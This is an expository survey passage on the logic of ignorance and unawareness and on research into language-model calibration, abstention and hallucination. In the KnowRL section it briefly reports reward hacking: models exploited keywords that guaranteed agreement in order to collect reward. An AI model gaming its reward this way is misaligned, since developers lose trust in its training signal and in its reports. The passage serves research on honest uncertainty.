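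Fine proves a general result of this kind for the logic T. Without KK, it is consistent to be ignorant at any selection of orders and not at the others. It is also consistent to know of one's ignorance at any given order, to know that one knows of it, and so on indefinitely. Someone who accepts Williamson's argument from margins for error therefore cannot simply add Fine's conclusion to it. Negative introspection fails on both views. At 5, the subject does not know that the value is at least 5, but he cannot exclude 6, where he would know it, so he does not know that he lacks this knowledge.

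The two views also differ on whether a careful person near the boundary of her knowledge can know that she can't tell whether she knows something. She may know this if her knowledge has margins, but she never can if she satisfies KK.

### Asserting or estimating what one cannot know

*We Don't Know We Don't Know*, a paper on the logic of assertion, accepts Fine's theorem but argues that people can still justifiably assert second-order ignorance. In its logic, an assertion is justified if a proof of its content exists, whether or not anyone ever finds it. The logic has separate operators for "there is a proof that *p*" and "it is known that *p*". The only link between them is that nobody can know *p* to be false if there is a proof that *p* is true. A proof that someone is second-order ignorant can therefore exist even though that person cannot know its conclusion.

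This works because the logic separates the person who asserts from the person who is ignorant. As the paper acknowledges, it would be puzzling for one person to have both a proof of *p* and a proof that she does not know *p*. The reply therefore explains how Holmes can be justified in asserting Watson's second-order ignorance, but not how Watson could be justified in asserting his own. The paper's scientific examples are also less clear than its logic. One is that researchers have no idea what strategy the brain uses to process smells. They evidently know that they have no idea, so this looks like ordinary ignorance.

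Watson can do better by estimating. Suppose he knows that intruders come on only two nights in a hundred. On a silent night his evidence excludes nothing, so it supports a probability of 98% that nobody came. Whenever nobody comes, he is second-order ignorant, so he can be 98% confident that he is, even though he cannot know it. Fine's theorem limits knowledge but not probability estimates, so a system that marked its ignorance with a graded score would not conflict with it.

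### The unawareness theorem

Watson could have thought about the silence but did not. Ignorance is deeper when the matter has never crossed the person's mind. Dekel and colleagues mention a man planning a house who did not foresee that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wanted. It would be absurd to say he knew he was ignorant of this. Economists are interested in such cases because people cannot write contracts that cover possibilities they have not thought of. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, describes the condition as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information.

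Since unawareness violates negative introspection, it seemed natural to model it with structures like the one for Watson, in which negative introspection fails. Dekel and colleagues proved that this does not work. In their framework an *event* is a set of possible states, such as all the states in which it rains. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows that event E has occurred, and U(E) is the set of states in which she is unaware of E. The symbol ¬ stands for all the states outside a set, Ω for the set of all states and ∅ for the empty set. The theorem uses three axioms about unawareness and one about knowledge:

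- *Plausibility*: if she is unaware of an event, she does not know it and does not know that she does not know it. U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E)
- *KU introspection*: she never knows, of a particular event, that she is unaware of it. KU(E) = ∅
- *AU introspection*: if she is unaware of an event, she is unaware of being unaware of it. U(E) ⊆ UU(E)
- *Necessitation*: she knows whatever is true in every state. K(Ω) = Ω

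Schipper gives the derivation in one line:

U(E) ⊆ UU(E) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(E) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

Suppose the man is unaware of the regulations. By AU introspection, he is unaware of being unaware of them. By Plausibility, he does not know that he does not know that he is unaware of them. By KU introspection, there is no state in which he knows that he is unaware of them. It is therefore true in every state that he does not know he is unaware of them, so by Necessitation he knows this. That contradicts the result from Plausibility. The same argument applies to any event, so the agent is unaware of nothing.

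Replacing Necessitation with the assumption that people know whatever follows from what they know does not help much. Dekel and colleagues show that anyone who is unaware of even one thing would then know nothing.

AU introspection is the axiom that fails in the Watson model. Watson is unaware of the possibility of a male intruder only in the silent state. Because the model identifies events with sets of states, it treats "Watson is unaware of this possibility" as the same event as "nobody came". Watson always knows that he does not know that nobody came, so he is aware of that event. The model therefore makes him aware of his own unawareness of a male intruder.

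### Replies to the unawareness theorem

Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to these models' use of states to describe both how the world might be and how the agent thinks it might be. If the agent has never thought of the regulations, her picture of the world should contain nothing about them, true or false.

In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) respond by using several sets of states that differ in how much detail they can describe. Schipper illustrates the approach with a firm worth $100 a share. The owner has thought of a possible lawsuit that would lower the price by $20, and a potential buyer has thought of a possible innovation that would raise it by $20. Neither has thought of the other's possibility. The model has one set of states that describes both possibilities, one for only the lawsuit, one for only the innovation and one that describes neither.

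The owner can consider only states described in terms of the lawsuit alone. In those states, the buyer can consider only states described in terms of neither matter. The owner can therefore know that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit while being unaware of the innovation himself. The last step of the derivation fails because "The owner does not know that he is unaware of the innovation" is true in every state where it can be expressed, but it cannot be expressed in the states he considers, so he does not know it.

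Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, keep a single set of states and argue that the axioms about unawareness need not hold in all of them. Some states represent situations the theorist wants to describe, while others are in the model only because the agent cannot rule them out. For example, a theorist who models rational players who suspect each other of being irrational has to include states with irrational players, but isn't predicting that any player will be irrational. Similarly, the axioms should hold in the states that represent the situations being described, but they can fail in the others.

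Fritz and Lederman add that the axioms themselves give a reason to allow such failures. By AU introspection and Plausibility, someone who is unaware of an event does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of it. The usual way to model someone who does not know a claim is to include a state where the claim is false. Here, that is a state in which she does know that she is unaware of the event, which violates KU introspection. The contradiction disappears if the axioms need to hold only where they are meant to, as Fritz and Lederman prove with a three-state model.

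A drawback of their reply is that it treats logically equivalent sentences as having the same content, because it identifies events with sets of states drawn from a single set. "There is a black hole and there is no black hole" then has the same content as "there is a sheep and there is no sheep", so a person who has never heard of black holes counts as aware of the first if she is aware of the second. Fritz and Lederman accept this for attention and for the ability to conceive of something. They treat the ability to process a sentence as a separate kind of awareness, which may matter more for a system that works on text.

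Other replies change an axiom. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, revises Necessitation, and Holliday weakens Plausibility. Holliday also objects to a common definition on which people are unaware of something if they don't know it and don't know that they don't know it. This definition would make the deceived investor unaware of the firm's profitability, although he thinks about it and believes the firm is profitable. He may well be unaware of the type of fraud that deceived him, but that is separate from whether he is aware of the firm's profitability.

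### Not knowing something and not knowing this

None of these replies depends on denying KU introspection for the agent's actual situation. Even if the man planning his house cannot know, at the time, that he is unaware of the driveway regulations, he can still know that there is something he has not thought of. Similarly, a proofreader can know that a long book contains a misprint without knowing which word it is.

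Fritz and Lederman use a model with four states to show that an agent can know she is unaware of something without there being anything in particular that she knows she is unaware of. In state 1, she cannot rule out any of the four states, and she cannot conceive of any difference between states 2, 3 and 4. In state 2 she could not conceive of the difference between 3 and 4, in state 3 the difference between 2 and 4, and in state 4 the difference between 2 and 3. There is some distinction she cannot conceive of in every state, so in state 1 she knows that she is unaware of something. But no single distinction is inconceivable to her in all four states, so there is no particular distinction that she knows she is unaware of.

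The general claim that one is ignorant in ways one hasn't noticed is easy to justify, because anyone who has been surprised often enough has good evidence for it. A chatbot that adds "I may be wrong" to every reply is making this kind of claim, but the warning doesn't help a reader see that the chatbot is more likely to be right about Einstein's birthday than about Adam Kalai's.

The unawareness theorem does little to show that a model cannot recognise its ignorance on a particular question, because the question itself raises the subject. Dekel and colleagues note that a doctor fifty years before their paper was unaware of AIDS, but if someone had asked her what it was, she would have known that she did not know. A language model asked about Kalai's birthday resembles the doctor after she has been asked. Experiments such as those with invented names and recent events can test whether models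 respond as she would. Unawareness remains a problem for whatever the question leaves out, such as a driveway regulation that nobody has mentioned.

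## The view that prediction alone gives a model calibrated confidence

An agent can estimate its own ignorance despite the logical limits on knowing it, as when Watson assigns a 98% probability to being second-order ignorant. On the statistical view, next-token training produces such estimates as a by-product. The loss is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by stating its true probability. Training should therefore move a model's probabilities towards the real frequencies. This reasoning is straightforward for single tokens, but it applies less clearly to whole answers, which can span many tokens and be worded in many ways.

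### Multiple choice, P(True) and P(IK)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) avoided the problem of wording by using multiple-choice questions. The researchers gave Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters questions with lettered options and measured the probability each model assigned to each letter. The largest models were well calibrated on many question sets, including MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. It got much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely. To use that option well, a model has to judge whether each answer is correct instead of ranking the answers against each other.

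*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* tested calibration on open questions by asking a model whether one of its own answers was true or false. *P(True)* is the probability the model gives to "true". Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With twenty examples, it was reasonably calibrated, and the answers that the 52-billion-parameter model rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers in general.

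A model estimates *P(IK)*, the probability that "I know" the answer, before there is any answer to judge. Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers to each question from the model. If 20 were right, for example, they trained the model on 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", using an extra output added to predict P(IK). They then tested how well P(IK) separated the questions the model usually got right from the rest.

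| Test questions | AUC after training on trivia only | AUC after training on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Missing word in a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Short Python programs | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The high values in the second column show that the models could learn to estimate their own success, but only from questions of the same kind with known answers. The first column shows that the skill transferred unevenly. P(IK) did respond sensibly to new information. The largest model had a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article containing the answer preceded the question.

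P(IK) might reflect how hard a question is for anyone, so Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different text. On trivia questions that only A got right, the average P(IK) was 46% for A and 41% for B. On those that only B got right, it was 41% for A and 48% for B. Each model's P(IK) therefore depended partly on what that model itself knew, but the difference was small.

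### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model's calibration before and after post-training. On part of MMLU, the base model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right. Post-training, which included *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (rewarding the model for answers that people prefer), made this match much worse. The model's accuracy did not fall, since the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions.

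Such damage is sometimes easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues found it in an assistant made from their own models, and largely removed it by raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's probabilities more even. The same temperature worked for three different sets of questions, which suggests that the assistant's confidence was too extreme but still carried information about which answers were right.

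*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) later repeated the comparison on six open models, using MMLU. The *expected calibration error*, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence, was between 0.04 and 0.10 for the base models and between 0.11 and 0.42 for the assistants made from them. Most of the increase came from the training that turned them into assistants, and a little came from the chat format.

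Some of this damage may be beyond repair. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) found in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* that many assistants put nearly all their probability on one letter whether or not it is right. Changing the temperature cannot restore the distinction between right and wrong answers once the probabilities no longer contain it. However, reasoning models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which write out their working before they answer, largely kept or improved on the calibration of their base models, while those from OpenAI and Mistral did not.

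### Confidence in a meaning

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend the statistical view from single letters to free-text answers. They draw many answers to a question from the model and group those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. The share of answers in the largest group is the model's *semantic confidence*. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions where this share is, say, 70%, the largest group has the right answer 70% of the time.

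DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so its semantic confidence on that small sample is one third. A model that always gives 14 March for Einstein's birthday has a semantic confidence of 100%.

Software does the grouping, and *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) warns that this clustering can introduce its own errors into the measurement.

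### The gain that a miscalibrated model leaves unused

Next-token training is not defined in terms of meaning, so it is surprising that it produces semantic calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this with an example. Suppose a model's semantic confidence is 70% on each of 100 questions, but its most common answer is right on only 60 of them. For each question, one could multiply the probability of every wording of that answer by 9/14 (about 0.64), then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. The most common answer would then have a probability of 60%, and every other answer would be a third more probable than before.

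On the 60 questions where the most common answer is right, the penalty rises by ln(0.7/0.6), or 0.154. On the other 40, it falls by ln(4/3), or 0.288. The total penalty falls by about 2.3, or 0.023 per question, so the original model could have had a lower loss without learning any new facts.

The same calculation works for any confidence *c* and accuracy *a*. If the probability of the most common answer is multiplied by e^τ before rescaling, the average loss changes by

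ln(1 − *c* + *c*·e^τ) − *a*τ

The slope of this expression at τ = 0 is *c* − *a*. If confidence exceeds accuracy, a small decrease in τ reduces the loss, and if accuracy exceeds confidence, a small increase does. When the two are equal, the loss is lowest at τ = 0, so changing τ cannot reduce it.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove in general that a model is semantically calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no reweighting of this kind would lower its loss on them. The size of the reweighting may depend only on the model's semantic confidence. They call such a model *locally loss-optimal*. A model may meet this condition without knowing most of the answers.

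### Why the model must predict itself

A language model cannot rescale whole answers, because it writes one token at a time. To make the correction in the example, it would have to make "Paris" less likely and "Rome" more likely as the first word, and also adjust "The", which could begin either answer. If *g* is the chance that an answer starting with a given token falls in the largest group, the model has to multiply that token's probability by 1 − *g* + 0.64*g*, then rescale the token probabilities to sum to 1. The factor is 0.64 for "Paris", 1 for "Rome", and about 0.75 for "The" if 70% of the answers that start with it name Paris.

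The model also needs some internal equivalent of the 70% before it starts to write, because on questions where its confidence is 90%, it might need a different correction or none. These quantities all describe the model's own upcoming answers. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that a base model will be calibrated on questions where it can easily learn to predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone. It needs to predict only how likely it is to answer "Paris", not whether that answer is right.

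Some links in this argument are proved and others are conjectured. The equivalence between calibration and local loss-optimality has a full proof, which also covers models that are only approximately calibrated. There is also a proof that a model with access to the values of *g* could carry out the reweighting with a small additional circuit. This shows that the correction is easy to represent, but the argument depends on it being easy to learn. The argument also assumes that training leaves no easily learned improvement unused. An earlier theorem about neural networks supports a version of this assumption but doesn't establish it for language models.

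The assumption is plausible partly because developers watch these models' loss on text outside the training set and stop training before it begins to rise. Developers of image classifiers often train past that point because the number of errors is still falling, and Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that this is why some image classifiers are badly overconfident.

### Three predictions and 650 evaluations

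Nakkiran and colleagues tested base models and assistants from four families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, at school level, and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA). They prompted the models for a short answer, a full sentence or, for mathematics, step-by-step reasoning. For each question, they sampled 50 answers, and they ran over 650 evaluations in all.

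The first prediction was that base models would be calibrated when they answered directly, and nearly all of them were. Whether they answered in a word or a sentence made little difference, which fits the idea that a model's confidence applies to the meaning of its answer.

The second prediction was that post-training could break calibration when it optimises something other than a proper scoring rule, such as a reward. Many of the assistants were miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident. A comparison of three related 7-billion-parameter models is more informative. The base model and a version trained further to imitate example answers, with the same loss as next-token training, were both better calibrated than a version trained on people's preferences between answers. Nakkiran and colleagues blame "instruction-tuning procedures" in general in the abstract of the later conference version,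 but this comparison supports the narrower prediction about post-training that doesn't optimise a proper scoring rule.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares ways of further training one 4-billion-parameter assistant on the same data. The assistant's calibration error was 0.034 after imitation training and 0.135 after reinforcement learning.

The third prediction was that step-by-step reasoning could make a model miscalibrated, because a model that has to work out an answer cannot predict it beforehand. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were miscalibrated, but they were underconfident. If 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the same answer and the rest reach various others, semantic confidence is 60%, but the most common answer on such problems may be right almost every time.

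Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition about self-prediction directly. They added a small set of trainable weights to base models of five sizes and trained the weights to predict the original model's final answers straight from the question. The models that learned this most easily were also the best calibrated. The comparison had only 15 data points, all from school mathematics, and most of the poor results came from step-by-step reasoning. It supports a link between self-prediction and calibration but does not show that self-prediction causes calibration.

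This kind of self-prediction is very different from the ability to describe oneself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models saw the exact test questions and predicted in words how they would behave on them, but their predictions correlated only weakly with their behavior (0.24 on average). A base model's probabilities might reflect a good estimate of its own answers even if the model could not state that estimate.

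Among base models answering directly, calibration did not improve with accuracy. Models with under a billion parameters got many more questions wrong than the largest ones, but their confidence was correspondingly lower. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size, but they measured it on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. If Nakkiran and colleagues are right, a larger model can answer more questions correctly without necessarily being better at estimating how likely its answers are to be correct.

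### Agreement after post-training

The strongest challenge to the second and third predictions comes from Müller and colleagues, who collected 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions from assistants and reasoning models. They excluded base models, which handled the long tasks too poorly. They drew ten answers to each prompt and used the share that agreed as the measure of confidence. This measure tracked accuracy well across model families, even on hard questions that took over a thousand tokens to answer. The same models' stated percentages and P(True) were nearly useless as confidence estimates.

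The two sets of results do not directly contradict each other. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument does not guarantee that models trained on rewards are calibrated, but it does not rule it out. The measurements also differ. One of Müller and colleagues' main measures is the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which would be perfect even for a model that was always 15 points overconfident. They also had models judge each option of a multiple-choice question separately, which leaves only two verdicts to agree on. But they report that their calibration plots look good too, so these differences may not fully explain why the results differ.

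Agreement among a model's answers might also be informative for a reason unrelated to the loss. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) observes that agreement indicates correctness when right answers cluster and wrong ones scatter. Different mistakes in a long calculation, for example, seldom lead to the same number. If this is why agreement works for reasoning models, its success is not evidence that next-token training taught them to estimate their own knowledge.

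Agreement can also be high because post-training has reduced the variety of a model's answers. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that assistants given an open request, such as to think of a food, settle on one topic before their first word. Such a model's answers should be easy to predict from the question, but their consistency would not show that they are right. Self-prediction therefore leads to calibration only if training also ties the model's probabilities to how often it is right.

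### What an average shows about one question

Calibration is measured over a set of questions. Suppose a base model has 70% semantic confidence on each of 100 questions and answers 70 correctly. It might get 45 of 50 questions about rivers right, but only 25 of 50 about minor saints. The model would be perfectly calibrated on the whole set but overconfident about the saints. The theorem allows this because its reweightings depend only on the model's confidence, not on the subject of the question.

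Averages do hide differences of this kind. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that the average calibration error of LLaMA3, a family of open models, was 4.6% in English and 23.1% in other languages. Nakkiran and colleagues offer a partial answer. If a model can easily recognise which group a question belongs to, correcting its confidence for that group is an easy way to reduce the loss, so training should already have done it. A model that can tell questions about saints from questions about rivers should therefore be calibrated on each. This argument does not apply where the model cannot recognise the group, or where the group is too rare in the training text to affect the loss much.

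Semantic confidence does not show which side of the knowledge boundary a single question is on. If 35 of 50 answers agree, the 35 may all be right, or they may all be wrong and at most 15 right. For a calibrated model, the shared answer is right on 70% of such questions. Confidence near 100% is more useful because the shared answer can then be wrong on only a few questions, though on those the model may repeat the same false answer every time. Kalai and colleagues prove that calibrated base models must make some errors.

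Calibrated confidence is therefore more informative about individual questions when it varies more widely. Model A's confidence in the earlier table did not vary at all. If a calibrated model's confidence does vary, it must distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than chance, because the model's answers at 90% confidence are right more often than those at 30%.

In the theorem, an answer is "right" if it agrees with the answers in the text that the model learned to predict. Where people often repeat a misconception, a model can match that text and still be confidently wrong, so Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect their result to hold on questions chosen to target common misconceptions.

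Low confidence is also ambiguous, because a model that knows hundreds of Nobel laureates may give a different name each time it is asked for one. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, built a set of 12,000 factual questions to study such cases. As the number of correct answers to a question rose, models were right more often, but their measured confidence fell. Disagreement between a model's answers indicates ignorance only when the question has one correct answer, and even then it does not show whether more data would have removed the uncertainty.

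## The view that models must be taught to act on their uncertainty

A base model asked for Adam Kalai's birthday prints a single date even if it gives every date the same probability. It will reply "I don't know" only if that is a likely continuation of the question. People who write "I don't know" are describing gaps in their own knowledge, and those gaps have little to do with the model's. Many researchers conclude that learning to predict text gives a model a usable signal of its own ignorance, but that further training has to teach the model to act on it.

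### Why a calibrated model invents facts

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that good prediction can require invented facts. Their theorem covers *arbitrary* facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday. They assume that the training text contains no errors, that each of its *n* documents states at most one such fact, and that the statements missing from it are on average equally likely to be true. Then, for at least 99% of training sets,

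rate of invented facts ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 300*F*/*H* − 7/√*n*

Here *M* is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*. *F* is the number of true facts, and *H* is the number of equally plausible falsehoods.

An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of facts that appear only once in a text to predict how often new ones will appear. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in a training text concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. The next birthday statement from the same source then has about a 20% chance of concerning somebody new. A calibrated model matches this frequency, so it assigns about 20% of its probability to birthday statements about people who are absent from the training text. But it has no information that distinguishes the right date from the other 364, so nearly all of these statements are false. The birthdays seen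 once are used only to make the estimate, and the model may repeat them correctly. Its errors then concern the people who are absent from the text.

The original bound is of no use for birthdays, because with 364 false dates for every true one, the term 300*F*/*H* is 0.82. Kalai and colleagues later proved a sharper version that also covers questions and "I don't know" replies. The corresponding term in that version is only 2/364. With 100 million training examples, a perfectly calibrated model would give false answers to at least 18% of birthday questions, if questions about each person came up as often as they do in the training text. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method that errs about 20% of the time, so the bound cannot be much higher. Adding "I don't know" replies to the training text would not remove the errors, because a calibrated model would only give such replies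 as often as they occur there.

Neither theorem explains every hallucination. There is no statistical reason for a model to invent the results of sums, which follow rules, or the titles of books, which usually appear many times in the training data. Models have still invented many book and article titles, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be one cause.

### Producing an answer and judging one

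Kalai and colleagues derive the sharper bound from a general connection between producing statements and judging them. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are falsehoods, picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this quiz if one counts it as accepting a statement whenever it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

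error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate on the quiz − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in real text.

The inequality follows from the two kinds of mistake that the model can make on the quiz. If it accepts a falsehood, it has given that falsehood a probability above 1/|E| and will generate it that often. If it rejects true statements that make up 30% of real text, then a calibrated model must also put 30% of its probability on statements it rejects. Each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones total at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the 30% goes to falsehoods. On birthdays it has never seen, a model can do little better on the quiz than guess at random, so when it generates such birthdays it is wrong nearly every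 time.

The connection also covers errors that don't come from missing facts. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often chose each word based only on the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so such a model treats them identically and must choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time.

Next-token training keeps δ small because otherwise a simple reweighting would lower the loss, which is much the same reason Nakkiran and colleagues gave for semantic calibration. Training on the loss therefore makes the model calibrated, and this leads to errors wherever the model cannot tell true statements from false ones.

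Errors are still avoidable. A program that answered only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated in the sense of these theorems because it would predict ordinary text poorly. But a different sense of calibration matters to a user who asks how sure a system is. A system could refuse most questions about obscure birthdays and still attach accurate confidence percentages to the answers it gives.

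### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers could use post-training to turn a predictor into a system of this kind, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage them from doing so. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing therefore scores at least as well on average as abstaining, however low the model's confidence. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an admission of ignorance may score below a passable answer that contains hallucinations.

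They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, and charging *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. "I don't know" still earns zero. An answer that has a probability *p* of being right then earns, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of an error | Average score at 60% confidence | Average score at 80% confidence |
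|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

At a threshold of 0.75, a model should therefore give an answer it holds with 80% confidence and withhold one it holds with 60%. Some human exams have long deducted points for wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance test and earlier versions of the American SAT. Stating the penalty in the question itself is new, and it lets the same model guess freely in a pub quiz and be cautious about the load limit of a lift.

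Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the proposal on four leading models of 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), using the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA. All four abstained more often as the threshold rose, so they had some usable estimate of their chances of being right. But at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

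The same experiment tested a simple remedy in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors but also lowered the headline score. When the question stated the penalty, the remedy raised the score at every penalty tested. This supports the claim that ordinary grading makes caution look like a defect. The experiment cannot show whether developers would have built more cautious models under other tests.

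### Fine-tuning on a model's own right and wrong answers

The simplest way to teach a model to abstain starts with finding out which questions it already answers correctly. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a base model each training question once and compared its reply with the answer key. For each question, they built a training example containing the question, the correct answer and a follow-up asking whether the model was sure. The example ended with "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" otherwise. They then trained the model on these examples with the standard next-token loss.

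"R-Tuning: Instructing Large Language Models to Say 'I Don't Know'" examined whether the skill carried over by training models on half the subjects in a dataset and testing them on the other half. It compared R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers alone, using average precision, which ranks a model's answers by confidence and is higher when the correct ones come first.

| Model | ParaRel (factual questions), ordinary | ParaRel, R-Tuning | MMLU, ordinary | MMLU, R-Tuning |
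|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA, 3 billion parameters | 68.4 | 69.4 | 26.1 | 24.8 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 78.1 | 74.6 | 66.4 | 68.7 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 64.1 | 77.3 | 67.4 | 77.4 |

Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" independent of the task. On new subjects, however, only the largest model gained much, and on ParaRel part of its advantage comes from an oddly poor result for ordinary fine-tuning. A more telling variant of the method sorted questions by how much ten of the model's own answers disagreed, instead of using the answer key, and labelled the half with the most disagreement "unsure". This generally worked better than the original, so the model's own inconsistency was enough to teach it when to say that it was unsure.

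Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained models to estimate the probability that a finished answer is right. They graded about 20,000 answers from LLaMA-2 and Mistral models and compared several ways of using the grades. A probe on the model's last layer, which left the model unchanged, beat the untrained methods on multiple-choice questions. On open questions, good results required adjusting the model itself with a small set of added weights. Asking models how confident they were gave poor calibration, which did not improve as the models became more accurate. Grouping ten sampled answers by meaning gave good calibration but separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly.

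Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat the untrained methods, and more examples helped less after about 5,000. That is far too few to teach a model which of countless facts it knows, so most of the information must already have been there. The probe's result suggests, however, that a simple classifier could not read all of it off the last layer. Kapoor and colleagues also penalised the adjusted model for drifting from its original predictions. The penalty cut the calibration error from 29.9% to 10.8% but raised the AUC only from 0.70 to 0.72, so it mainly corrected the size of the confidence estimates.

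### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a reasoning model for a right final answer and nothing else, which is the grading rule that Kalai and colleagues criticise. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. Their model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *c* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

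*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

The squared term is the *Brier score*, a proper scoring rule. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, stating 100% earns 0.2, and stating 0% earns nothing. In general, stating the true probability *p* earns *p*² on average, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

This second property is easy to lose. If the reward were the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. A similar problem arises if the reward for correctness is kept but the Brier term is replaced with the logarithmic penalty used in next-token training. An answer with an honest 60% confidence would then earn 0.6 − 0.67, or about −0.07, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

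Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which come with paragraphs to read. They had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and six other datasets, covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

| Model | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, six other datasets | AUC, six other datasets |
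|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Rewarded for right answers and accurate confidence | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward barely lowered accuracy on HotpotQA (62.1% against 63.0%). On the other datasets, rewarding only correct answers made calibration worse than in the base model, which is direct evidence that right-or-wrong grading does harm as a training signal. The prompt to analyse uncertainty had less effect than the new reward. Adding it to the conventionally trained model lowered calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

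Another result supports the idea that the signal exists before the training. In the model rewarded only for right answers, stated confidence was no better than chance, but the probabilities of the words in its answers separated right from wrong on HotpotQA with an AUC of 0.72. The model contained information about its errors that its stated confidence did not reflect. On the other datasets, the word probabilities reached an AUC of only 0.60, compared with 0.68 for the trained confidence statements, so training there did more than teach the model to report those probabilities.

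*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) trained models to judge what they could do without giving them correct answers. The models proposed tasks, judged eight times whether they could carry out each one, and earned a reward equal to the share of judgements that agreed with the majority. Over 30 rounds, the consistency of a Llama model's judgements about its own tasks rose from 33.6% to about 43%, which Kale and Dhami report as a relative gain of 28%. But a model that called every task feasible would also earn the full reward, and the models began to exploit keywords that guaranteed agreement until a filter removed such tasks. On an outside test of answerable and unanswerable questions, the score rose from 56 to 63, which is a real gain, though it mostly concerns questions that nobody could answer.

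### Rewarding "I don't know"

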